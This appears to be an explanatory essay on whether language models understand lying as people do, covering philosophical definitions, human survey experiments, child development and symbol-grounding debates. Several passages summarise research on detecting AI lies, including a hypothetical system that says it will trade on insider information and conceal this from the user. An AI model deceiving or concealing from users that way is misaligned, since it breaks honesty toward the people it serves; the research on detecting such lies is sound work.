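# Whether AI systems understand lying and sincerity as people do

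## The question, and the parts of a lie

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of human writing to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots and AI assistants are models of this kind with some further training. Human writing is full of lies, accusations of lying and promises to be honest, so a trained model can use the words "lie", "honest" and "sincere" fluently. It can define them and discuss whether one character in a novel deceived another. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a model has acquired the concepts that people use to understand deception, or only the wording that usually accompanies them. The difference matters to anyone who asks a model whether somebody is telling the truth, or who instructs a model to be honest and hopes it will understand the instruction as a person would.

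### Ana, Ben and the museum

Ana knows that the museum is closed today. Ben asks her about it, and she tells him, "The museum is open." He believes her and sets off.

Ana has lied. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and puts forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the four conditions of the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Ana meets all four. She has also deceived Ben, because deceiving someone means causing them to hold a false belief, on most accounts intentionally. If Ben had checked the museum's website and not believed her, Ana would still have lied but would not have deceived him. Deception also doesn't require a statement, since Ana could have misled Ben by walking towards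 the museum with a ticket in her hand.

Now suppose that Ana is mistaken. She has read last week's timetable, thinks the museum is open, and tells Ben so. She uses the same words as before, the museum is still closed, and Ben still makes a wasted trip. This is an honest mistake, not a lie, because Ana is sincere, meaning that she believes what she asserts. "Sincerity is measured against the mind, not against the world," Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity*, an encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of lying.

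Or suppose Ana tells Ben the museum is open because she believes it is closed and wants to send him there for nothing, but the staff have opened it after all. Something similar happens in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition Ana still lies, though some philosophers hold that a lie must also be false. She has not deceived Ben about the museum, but he wrongly thinks that she believes what she told him.

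In another version, Ana says only, "I saw people going in this morning." She did see people, but they were the cleaners. Ben concludes that the museum is open, as she intended. Her remark is a misleading statement, one that the speaker believes to be true and chooses so that the hearer will draw a false conclusion. Marsili gives the example of a student who tells the dean that a professor was sober during yesterday's lecture.

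Ana believes every word of the crowd remark, so she is sincere by the definition above. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* considers a broader definition, by which a speaker is insincere whenever she uses an assertion to mislead the hearer about the facts. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates what Ana believes from what she is trying to make Ben think. It is open to dispute, though. *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, a 2011 philosophy paper, presents counterexamples both to the simple view that a speaker is insincere just when she does not believe what she asserts and to the main proposals for replacing it.

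Finally, suppose Ana is an actor whose line to Ben's character is "The museum is open." She knows that the real museum across the street is closed. She has said something she believes is false, but nobody would call it a lie. One explanation is that she does not intend to deceive anyone. The other, which Marsili reports is gaining ground, is that she does not assert anything, because to assert something is to communicate that it is true and so to take responsibility for its truth. The two explanations lead to different conclusions about a student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The dean already knows that he did, but punishes only students who confess. The student cannot hope to deceive the dean, but he still asserts something false, and many philosophers count that as a lie.

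### What an observer has to keep track of

Counting the original lie, there are five stories, and Ana says the same sentence in four of them. In the lie and the honest mistake, the museum is also in the same state and Ben ends up with the same belief, so someone who recorded the conversation and then checked the museum could not tell the two apart. An observer needs five pieces of information to know what Ana has done.

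| Story | What Ana asserts | What is true | What Ana believes | What Ben comes to believe | What Ana intends | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The museum is open | Closed | Closed | Open | That Ben be wrong | Lie and deception |
| Honest mistake | The museum is open | Closed | Open | Open | To inform Ben | Error |
| Accidental truth | The museum is open | Open | Closed | Open | That Ben be wrong | Lie on the traditional definition; no deception about the museum |
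| Crowd remark | People went in | Closed, though people went in | Closed, though people went in | Open | That Ben be wrong | Misleading statement and deception |
| Stage line | Nothing | Closed | Closed | Nothing new | To perform the play | Neither lie nor deception |

An observer who ignores any of these will make a predictable error. If she checks only whether the sentence matches the facts about the museum, she will call the honest mistake a lie and the accidental truth honest. If she also considers Ana's belief, she will judge both correctly, but the stage line will look like a lie until she notices that Ana wasn't asserting anything. The crowd remark will look innocent until she works out what Ben will conclude from it. She must then ask whether Ana wanted him to conclude it, because if Ana had mentioned the crowd idly, she would not have deceived Ben, even though he would have reached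 the same false conclusion.

The parts of a lie are also nested. Ana wants Ben to believe that the museum is open, so a representation of her intention contains a representation of Ben's belief, which contains a claim about the museum. This nesting is a large part of why the concept is hard to learn.

### How a language model learns from text

Training begins with documents, mostly from the internet. Software cuts each one into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode possible meanings of the token. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts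 them based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

An automatic procedure compares the network's prediction with the next token in the document, which serves as the right answer. It then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it processes text, so that this token would have received a higher probability. For example, a document might say that Ana reads the notice on the museum door and tells Ben that the museum is open, and that Ben later discovers she had "lied". Training on that passage makes the network give "lied" a higher probability at that point, while training on a similar story about an honest mistake makes it give "lied" a lower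 one. The procedure does not specify what internal arrangement the network must use to make these predictions.

Developers then turn the network into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and by training it further to produce more of the outputs that human raters prefer. A model's outputs about its own honesty may therefore reflect what raters approved of as well as what the documents contained.

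The model's parameters stay fixed when someone uses the finished model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model produces each token. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for each possible next token. A selection rule then either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random according to the scores. The new token becomes part of the text, and the cycle repeats.

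A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They differ from one text to the next, and researchers with access to the model can record all of them, whereas a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of nerve cells at each point. If a model represents Ana's belief about the museum while processing her story, the activations should contain that representation. Researchers look for such representations with a probe, a simple classifier used to predict a property, such as whether a statement is false, from the recorded activations.

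### Mimicry and grasp

Two hypotheses are compatible with this kind of training. According to the mimicry hypothesis, a model produces the words that usually go with the concept of lying, having learned, for example, that "lied" tends to follow "secretly" or "looked away", but it cannot apply the concept when the wording contains no such cues. According to the grasp hypothesis, the model can apply the concept in those cases too, because it tracks something like the five columns of the table.

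Some critics think AI models can only mimic understanding because of how they are trained. Keller and Eisenmann cite David Leslie, who holds that models have no semantics because they string symbols together according to how likely the symbols are to occur together. They reply with an analogy to evolution, whose main objectives amount to survival and reproduction, but which produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. A simple objective can lead to complicated ways of meeting it. This is a good answer to Leslie, but it only shows that understanding is possible.

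In most text the hypotheses predict the same output, since people who write about lies tend to use the vocabulary of lying. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs cases in which wording and concept diverge. In the museum stories, for example, changing "Ana had read the notice on the door" to "Ana had not read the notice on the door" should turn a lie into an honest mistake. The verdict on the original lie should stay the same if the experimenter rewrites it as a police report, changing nearly every word, or gives Ana a warm voice and a steady gaze. A model that relies on wording will tend to miss the effect of the added "not" or to change its verdict when the lie is retold. The stories must also be new, because a model could have memorized the answers to published ones.

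Asking a model to define "lie" is a much weaker test, although it works tolerably well on people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in relatively few ways, so an examiner can choose a small set of questions, a "keystone", that a person will answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is correct everywhere. The same inference works for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

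The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether an example fit it roughly 27 times in 100, an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. They failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. In one exchange, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, said that it did not rhyme. Lying was not among the 32 concepts, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these rates don't show how a current model would handle Ana and Ben. Whatever the rates, a correct definition of lying is weak evidence that a system understands lying if it has read thousands of such definitions.

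Some evidence more closely related to deception suggests that models rely on wording. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral model judged whether texts were deceptive and explained its verdicts. When it mistook a deceptive text for a truthful one, one of its most common explanations was an honest tone. The paper also found a strong reliance on factual plausibility, which competent liars supply along with an honest tone. Researchers writing in Scientific American asked leading models to rate the reliability of news headlines and justify their ratings. Even when the models' ratings resembled people's, their justifications drew on patterns in language, while people referred to facts, earlier events and experience. Both findings rest on the models' explanations of their own verdicts, which can differ from the process that produced those verdicts.

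A model may also understand only some parts of a lie. It could follow what Ana believes but lose track of what she wants Ben to conclude. It would then judge the honest mistake correctly and misjudge the crowd remark. Keller and Eisenmann argue that it is an error to treat cognitive abilities as wholly present or wholly absent, and an experimenter can apply that argument to lying by testing each part of a lie.

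Having the concept of deception is also different from deceiving. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators, presumably without any concept of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. They suggest that if the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that points to a conditioned habit. Ana, by contrast, would drop her lie if she learned that Ben had just telephoned the museum.

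A machine can produce text that has the form of a deception without any aim to deceive. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether it "will" or "will not" trade on insider information, and another to decide whether it "will" or "will not" admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says that it will trade and will not admit it. The second flip does not depend on what the user will believe, so nothing in the system selects the concealment for its effect.

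Researchers who want to study lies by language models therefore need a working definition that depends on more than the output. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary prompting. This separates lies from honest mistakes and from errors that a model copies from its training text. But the definition covers only part of the table, namely what is true and a stand-in for what the speaker believes. It leaves out accidental truths, and a model that obeys the instruction "Lie when answering the following question" may be more like Ana on stage than Ana in the street. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is really a sincere error.

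A philosophical difficulty underlies these. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that, on the usual accounts, a liar must have beliefs and intentions and be able to make assertions, and that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models meet these conditions. A model could sort all five museum stories correctly and still be unable to lie.

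## How people use and learn the concept of lying

Since the early 1980s, psychologists and philosophers have studied how people judge cases like the museum stories, mostly by giving volunteers a short story about a speaker and asking whether she lied. Nearly all English-speaking adults agree that the plain lie is a lie and that the honest mistake is not. They disagree about accidental truths and about remarks like Ana's "I saw people going in".

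### Whether a lie has to be false

Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), told 170 Americans about Jacob, whose friend Mary is hiding from federal agents. Jacob thinks Mary is at her brother's house. In one version, he tells the agents she is at the grocery store, hoping to mislead them, but by bad luck she is there. In another, he honestly tells them she is at her brother's house, but she isn't. When Jacob's statement was dishonest but true, 78% of the volunteers said he had lied or had not told the truth. When it was honest but false, 8% did. The traditional definition predicts this result, since it depends only on what the speaker believes.

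The Turris doubted that volunteers who answered "yes" meant that Jacob had lied. With only "yes" or "no" to choose from, they might have said "yes" because Jacob thinks he is lying, or because "no" would seem to excuse him. The Turris therefore gave new volunteers answers that let them acknowledge Jacob's bad intention without saying that he had lied. Of these 41 people, 88% said that he had tried to tell a lie but failed, and only two said that he had succeeded. In another experiment, volunteers chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", and 10% said that he did lie. The Turris concluded that a lie must be false.

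Alex Wiegmann and two colleagues replied in 2016 that these answers had confused people. On the traditional definition, anyone who tries to lie and says the words has lied. A volunteer who thinks of lying this way can make little sense of "tried to lie but failed", and may take it to mean that Jacob tried to say something false but failed. When Wiegmann's group added to both answers that Jacob's statement turned out to be true, 81% said that he did lie. They also tried the Turris' wording on a story in which Jacob makes a promise, tries to keep it and can't. Most volunteers chose "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he had obviously made one, so the wording's results about lies are hard to trust.

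Turri and Turri's *Lying, Fast and Slow* (2021) continued the dispute with a new story. Karen thinks that her children swam in a neighbour's pool while he was away. She tells him that they didn't, and in fact they hadn't. When the only options were "lied" and "didn't lie", 67% of volunteers said that Karen lied. When the options were that she "thinks she lied" and actually did, or "thinks she lied" and actually didn't, only 26% said that she lied. The Turris took the drop as evidence that people who choose "lied" from the simpler options are describing how things look to Karen.

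Three later experiments with the same story count against this reading. In one, half of the 300 volunteers first read an instruction to answer from their own point of view, using every fact in the story. About 73% said that Karen lied, with or without the instruction. In another, 266 volunteers chose "thinks she lied but did not actually lie" and then had to say how that answer should count, and 58% counted it as "Karen did lie". In the last, both answer options described Karen's words as true, and 82% of 150 people still said that she had lied.

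| Story | Answers offered | Share choosing "lied" |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob | Yes or no | 78% |
| Jacob | Tried to lie and succeeded, or tried and failed | 5% |
| Jacob | Did lie, or only thinks he lied | 10% |
| Jacob | The same, with a reminder that his statement was true | 81% |
| Karen | Lied, or didn't lie | 67% |
| Karen | Thinks she lied and did, or thinks she lied but did not | 26% |
| Karen | Lied although it was true, or did not lie because it was true | 82% |

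The critics have the stronger argument. When a speaker tries to lie but accidentally says something true, most English speakers still call it a lie, and the low figures all come from one confusing answer format. But even when the wording is clear, about 20% to 40% of people say that the speaker didn't lie.

### A concept with typical and untypical cases

*Lying, Fast and Slow* also contains experiments that don't depend on the disputed answers, and in these the truth of a statement still affected whether people judged it a lie. In one story, Samantha covers for a colleague, Allen, who she believes is on an unauthorized coffee break. When volunteers had to judge such stories quickly, they called the speaker a liar 90% of the time if her statement was false and 59% of the time if it happened to be true. They also took about a fifth of a second longer to judge the true statements. The gap was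 similar when people had to think for at least thirty seconds, at 94% and 58%. When Turri and Turri asked for a single word to describe what Samantha said, 58% of volunteers used "lie" or a related word if her statement was false, and 20% did if it was true.

Neither strict definition explains these figures. If truth were irrelevant to lying, people would not call true statements lies thirty or more points less often than false ones. But if every lie had to be false, hardly anyone would have called the true statements lies. The Turris suggest that lying is a prototype concept, meaning that people judge a case by how closely it resembles a typical one. Flying is central to the idea of a bird, but penguins are still birds. Similarly, a typical lie is false, but a true statement can still be a lie, though a less obvious one. The Turris also consider that "lie" may have two meanings, one of which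 requires falsity, and admit that this would be hard to distinguish from a flexible prototype by experiment.

Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed a prototype for the English word "lie" in 1981. In a passage quoted on the language-history blog hellog (2016), they describe membership of such a category as "one of degree rather than of simple truth and falsity". Their prototype has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of the elements, and asked people to rate each from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie). In one story, Katerina tells her mother she is sick to avoid an arithmetic test, but when her mother takes her temperature, Katerina turns out to be ill. Of the 68 people who judged her, 50 said she lied and 14 said she did not, with an average rating of 5.16.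 Across the stories, ratings rose with the number of elements present, and belief mattered most, followed by intention and then actual falsity.

Coleman and Kay put belief at the centre of the concept, while the Turris put falsity there. They may disagree partly because the two usually go together. *The definition of lie* (Sweetser, 2012) traces the meaning of the word to a shared cultural model of how people exchange information. If speakers generally know what they are talking about, a false statement is usually one that the speaker believes to be false. Falsity is then a good sign of a lie even if it isn't what makes something a lie. This is a problem for people and machines learning the concept, because a learner that has seen only typical lies could take falsity, belief or intention as what defines a lie and be right nearly every time.

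### Questions, hints and photographs

Many philosophers hold that a liar must state the falsehood, so a question can mislead but can't be a lie. Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, tested whether ordinary speakers agree. In one story, Anna wants her classmate Billy to believe, falsely, that there is a maths exam tomorrow, so she texts him to ask whether he has revised for it. Between 82% and 89% of volunteers said that Anna lied, depending on whether they could also say separately that she misled or deceived him. Across eight such questions, the figure ranged from 72% to 97%.

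In a study of another 214 volunteers, Viebahn and colleagues tested whether people call every kind of deception a lie. In one story, a man packs his bags and leaves in a taxi so that a tiresome neighbour will think he has gone on a journey. When volunteers could also say that he misled or deceived the neighbour, only 30% said that he lied. In another story, a woman asks a physical therapist whether her son is all right. The therapist knows that the son died after leaving him the day before, but answers that he saw the son yesterday and that he was happy and healthy. Half of the volunteers said that the therapist lied when that was the only question, and 40% said so when they could also call him misleading or deceptive. For other true but misleading remarks, the share who said that the speaker lied ranged from 27% to 69%.

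The details of a story can matter more than the type of deception. In a story from *Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021), Emma buys a house with inherited money and later wins the lottery. When an acquaintance asks how she could afford the house, Emma, without speaking, shows a photograph of herself in front of it with a giant lottery cheque. Most volunteers in Britain and Russia counted the deceptive actions in this study as lies. People may have treated this case so differently from that of the man with the suitcases because Emma was answering a direct question, while he had not been asked anything.

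### How far people share a standard

Researchers have repeated Coleman and Kay's study in several languages. According to the review by Reins and colleagues, speakers in Saudi Arabia weighed the three elements in the same order as the Americans. In Ecuador and Spain, belief still came first, but falsity counted for more than intention. In Japan and Indonesia, falsity came first. *The analysis of perception of lying by Mandarin Chinese speakers* also found that falsity came first, but that Mandarin speakers gave intention more weight than Indonesians did.

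Erut (2021), in *Lying*, an anthropology dissertation, reports a much larger comparison, with 1,307 people in ten countries and eleven languages. The speaker's intention had the largest effect on whether people saw a lie, followed by falsity and then belief. This order differs from Coleman and Kay's, which Erut did not reproduce even in the United States. He points out that the earlier studies ranked average scores without checking whether the differences between them could be due to chance. His own ranking is not very secure either, because the plausible ranges for the three effects overlap and the eight stories differ in much more than the three elements. In one story, a guest thanks his boss's wife for a dreadful party, and in another, a nurse mixes up two patients' charts, so people's feelings about politeness or carelessness could easily affect the ranking.

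The agreement at the two ends of the scale is more convincing. All eleven populations that Erut ranked gave the highest rating to a man who eats a cake and blames the dog, and the lowest to a woman who truthfully says who ate the French fries. People in different countries can also agree on subtler cases. *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?* compared the answers of 3,660 people in ten countries about remarks that were literally true but conveyed something false, and found highly similar patterns across countries.

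A few communities seem to judge the basic cases differently. Erut describes Eve Danziger's work with speakers of Mopan Maya, who said that a person lied if she sincerely stated something false, but not if she tried to deceive and happened to speak the truth. In his own fieldwork with Shuar and Achuar communities in Ecuador, Erut found that people counted a false prediction as a lie whatever the speaker believed or intended. He suggests that they think a person can know the future, which makes a wrong prediction more like a false report.

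A machine that matched human usage would therefore need to get the clear cases right, but would have more freedom with the others. People split almost evenly on whether the therapist lied, so we can't mark a model wrong for either answer. The language of the test also matters. Erut notes that Japanese and Korean have no simple way to distinguish lying from unknowingly passing on a lie.

### How children learn the difference between a lie and a mistake

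Young children decide whether a statement is a lie by whether it is true. In puppet plays that Strichartz and Burton showed to children and adults in 1990, Chris thinks that the dog, Spot, is in the doghouse. He doesn't want his mother to know, so he tells her that Spot has run away, and Spot really has. About 70% of the adults said that Chris was lying. Preschoolers and first graders considered only whether a statement was true, so a six-year-old would tend to call Chris truthful and Ana's honest mistake a lie. Fifth graders, aged about ten or eleven, had begun to consider what the speaker believed but gave it less weight than adults did.

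Children can do better when the task is easier. Michael Siegal and Candida Peterson showed preschoolers mouldy bread with a spread hiding the mould. One toy bear had seen the mould and another had not, and both told a friend that the bread was fine to eat. When asked whether each bear had lied or made a mistake, many four-year-olds answered correctly. It probably helped that the question named both possibilities and that children already know something about mouldy food. So children can begin to tell a lie from a mistake at around four in favourable conditions, but they take several more years to do it reliably.

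To distinguish a lie from a mistake, a child has to understand that someone else can believe something false. Psychologists test this with a false-belief task, in which the child predicts what a mistaken person will do. Most hearing children pass the standard versions at about four or five. Studying deaf children can show how much language contributes, because those with signing parents learn a language from birth, while many with hearing parents have little access to one in their early years. Brenda Schick and colleagues found in 2007 that deaf children with signing parents did as well as hearing children, while those with hearing parents lagged behind, even on tasks that required very little language.

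Deaf children who came together in new schools in Nicaragua from the late 1970s created a sign language, and those who arrived later learned a richer version of it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first group, by then adults, used fewer signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing than the younger signers did, and did worse on a false-belief task that used pictures. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the task. Ordinary childhood development can't explain this improvement, because they were already adults.

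Researchers have suggested two ways in which language could help people learn about belief. Conversation lets them find out what others think, which is often invisible in behaviour. The grammar of belief reports may itself help too, because a sentence like "Ben thinks the museum is open" can be true when the museum is closed. A child who masters such sentences has a way to keep Ben's belief separate from the facts. Language models train on text that is full of conversations and belief reports, so the studies of deaf people give some support to the idea that a model could learn about belief from text.

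The studies of Nicaraguan signers don't show that text alone would be enough to understand mistaken beliefs. The signers had spent their lives among other people, seen them look for things in the wrong place, and discovered mistakes of their own. Language may have helped them organize what they already knew from experience. A model trained only on text has no such experience, though it has far more language than any child, including many descriptions of people being wrong. Studies of children can't show whether the extra text makes up for the missing experience, because all children have that experience. Children also learn about lying by doing it. A child who blames the dog for the missing cake soon finds out whether her mother believes her, while a model in its initial training only predicts what somebody else wrote about such an episode.

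### Giving the same stories to a model

A short search found no published study that gives a language model the stories about Jacob, Karen and the therapist and compares its answers with people's. The nearest evidence is about moral judgment. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rated 464 moral scenarios from psychology studies. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

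We can learn little about lying from this, because a model could achieve a high correlation by telling dreadful acts from harmless ones, even if it misjudged every accidental truth in the set. Moral ratings also leave out part of the concept. In Erut's data, the speaker's belief affected whether people judged a statement to be a lie but had almost no effect on whether they thought the speaker had done something bad. The 2025 paper also argues against treating models as stand-ins for people, partly because the models' answers clearly differed from people's when small changes of wording greatly altered a scenario's meaning. Adding "not" to the sentence about Ana and the notice on the door is a change of this kind.

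Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran 14 psychology studies on a version of GPT-3.5. The model reproduced the original result in three of the eight studies they could analyse. They could not analyse the other six because the model's answers hardly varied from one run to the next. That lack of variation would make the model a poor substitute for a group of volunteers, who split over the therapist. But it would not show that the model lacks the concept of lying, since an individual person may also give the same answer about the therapist every time. Both studies used models that are now very old, so neither is a good guide to what a current model would do.

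When researchers ask newer models to judge lies, they often supply the definition. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a language model reads a conversation and rates how likely it is that an AI assistant lied. The model is told that a lie is a statement the assistant believes to be false, that an honest error doesn't count, and that a lie may happen to be true. Supplying a definition makes sense if the aim is to catch lies, but a correct verdict then shows only that the model can apply a definition it has just read. Without that definition, the model might have used a different one.

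A better test would use eight new versions of the museum story, varying what Ana believes, whether the museum is open and whether she wants to deceive Ben, while changing as little else as possible. The model would be asked "Did Ana lie?" without being given a definition. A model that shares the ordinary English concept should almost always answer yes for the plain lie and no for the honest mistake. When Ana says something true that she believes is false, its answer should depend more on her belief than on whether the museum is open. If it reliably called the honest mistake a lie, it would be using the word as a six-year-old does, even if it could define the word well.

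The experimenter should also vary the answer options, as the researchers did with Karen, and include the story about the promise as a check. A model's answer might be that Jacob "failed to make a promise" because the wording misled it in the same way it misled people. Its verdicts about lies under that wording would then be as hard to interpret as people's.

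## Whether words learned from text can refer to anything

Tests like these assume that when a model outputs the word "lie", the word refers to lies. Some philosophers and linguists deny that it does. They argue that people see meaning in a model's output, but that the output has none of its own. If they are right, a model could give the expected answer to all eight versions of the museum story without having said anything about Ana.

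The dispute is about grounding, whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. People seem to ground a word like "dog" partly by meeting dogs, but the training data of a text-only model contains only other words.

### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself shut in a room with a shelf of rule books. People outside send in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He compares the shapes of the characters with his rules, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe, and sends back answers that make good sense to a Chinese reader. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, explains that Searle aimed this "Chinese room" at the theory that the mind is a computing system. The argument runs:

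1. Searle can follow the rules perfectly and still understand no Chinese.
2. A computer running a program only follows rules of this kind.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese.

Arguments like Searle's Chinese room need a further premise, that rules about the form of symbols can never produce meaning alone. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes this point from Paul and Patricia Churchland and adds that the premise is an empirical claim and could be false. The Chinese room can't establish the premise, because Searle only does the looking up, and we wouldn't expect a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese either.

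Another reply puts the room inside a robot that has sensors and can move about. According to Gubelmann, most philosophers think this reply fails, because the sensors' signals would reach Searle as more marks he can't read. If they are right, adding a camera to a chatbot doesn't answer Searle's argument either.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol inside a machine can be about something in the world without a person to interpret it. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his illustration in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. If the dictionary were in English, she would look up "lie" and find "false" and "believe", then look up "believe" and find more words she didn't know.

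1. The learner can connect words only with other words.
2. A definition tells her what a word is about only if she already knows what some of the words in it are about.
3. At the start, she doesn't know what any word is about.
4. Therefore, she can never find out what any word is about.

Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to the senses, through stored images of things and the features that distinguish one category from another. Coelho Mollo and Millière question whether a language model is in the learner's position. Its training text consists mostly of things people wrote while dealing with the world, rather than definitions, and the patterns in it reflect the world's structure. For example, people tend to report events in the order they happened. A learner who studied those patterns would have more information than a dictionary provides, although she would still have to connect the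 patterns to things in the world.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and write to each other by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

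1. The meaning of a word is a relation between the word and something outside language, such as an object or what the speaker wants to communicate.
2. The octopus has access only to the forms of words.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from forms alone.
4. Therefore, the octopus does not learn what the words mean.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away. If a bear attacked one of the islanders and she asked how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus could not help her, because it had never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. Gubelmann replies that most people couldn't help her either, though they would understand the question. He adds two more islanders who are experts at fighting off bears and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could learn from their conversation how to give excellent advice,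 still without having encountered a stick.

This refutes the prediction but not the conclusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the octopus's messages still seem empty even if it is so skilled that the islanders might never notice the change.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this impression rests on a mistaken idea of what makes words refer. They describe a picnic at which ants happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

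Luke knows of Peano only from one sentence he read, which wrongly said something about Peano that is true of Gödel. Luke's "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it leads back, through many speakers and writers, to Peano himself. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this account of reference. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so partly because she defers to people who know about trees. Putnam also imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the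 same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were talking about different liquids, because their words had different histories.

A model trained on the sentence that misled Luke could produce the same false claim about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say that the model's lack of experience of Peano isn't enough to make its output like the ants' trail, since Luke has no experience of him either. The important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

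One objection is that a speaker must intend to refer to something. If this means intending to talk about whoever fits her beliefs, Luke's case refutes it. A weaker requirement, that she intend to use the word as others do, is harder to dismiss, since Luke plausibly has that intention and a model may have none. Philosophers also disagree about whether the chain of communication includes models. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that it extends to their names and words for kinds of thing. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls that strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models' names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that their outputs can be true or false.

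If reference does work through chains of use, a speaker needs to know very little to refer to something. Luke refers successfully even though he is wrong about the only thing he thinks he knows. A model's "lie" could therefore refer to lies even if the model regularly called honest mistakes lies. We can use this account to answer the claim that a model's words are about nothing, but not to tell whether the model understands lying or only mimics understanding.

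### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states, as well as its words, can refer to anything. A language model processes vectors according to their numerical values alone. The vector grounding problem is how these lists of numbers could be about anything outside the model, independently of how people interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière find that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different connections.

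| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "dog" | Example for "lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | Dogs | Lies |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and what a body perceives or does | The sight of a dog, the feel of its fur | Perhaps a blush, though honest people blush too |
| Relational | A representation and other representations | "Pet", "furry" | "False", "believe", "deceive" |
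| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Agreeing which dog they mean | Agreeing whether a misleading remark counts |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of information | Facts about breeds | A legal code's entry on perjury |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Connecting the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog, for instance, doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

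Coelho Mollo and Millière base their account of when an internal state refers to something on theories of how brain states represent things. These theories set two main conditions, one of which is the information condition. It requires that the state carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and that the system use this information. Some cells in the visual part of the brain meet this condition, because they respond to edges in a scene and later stages of processing depend on their responses.

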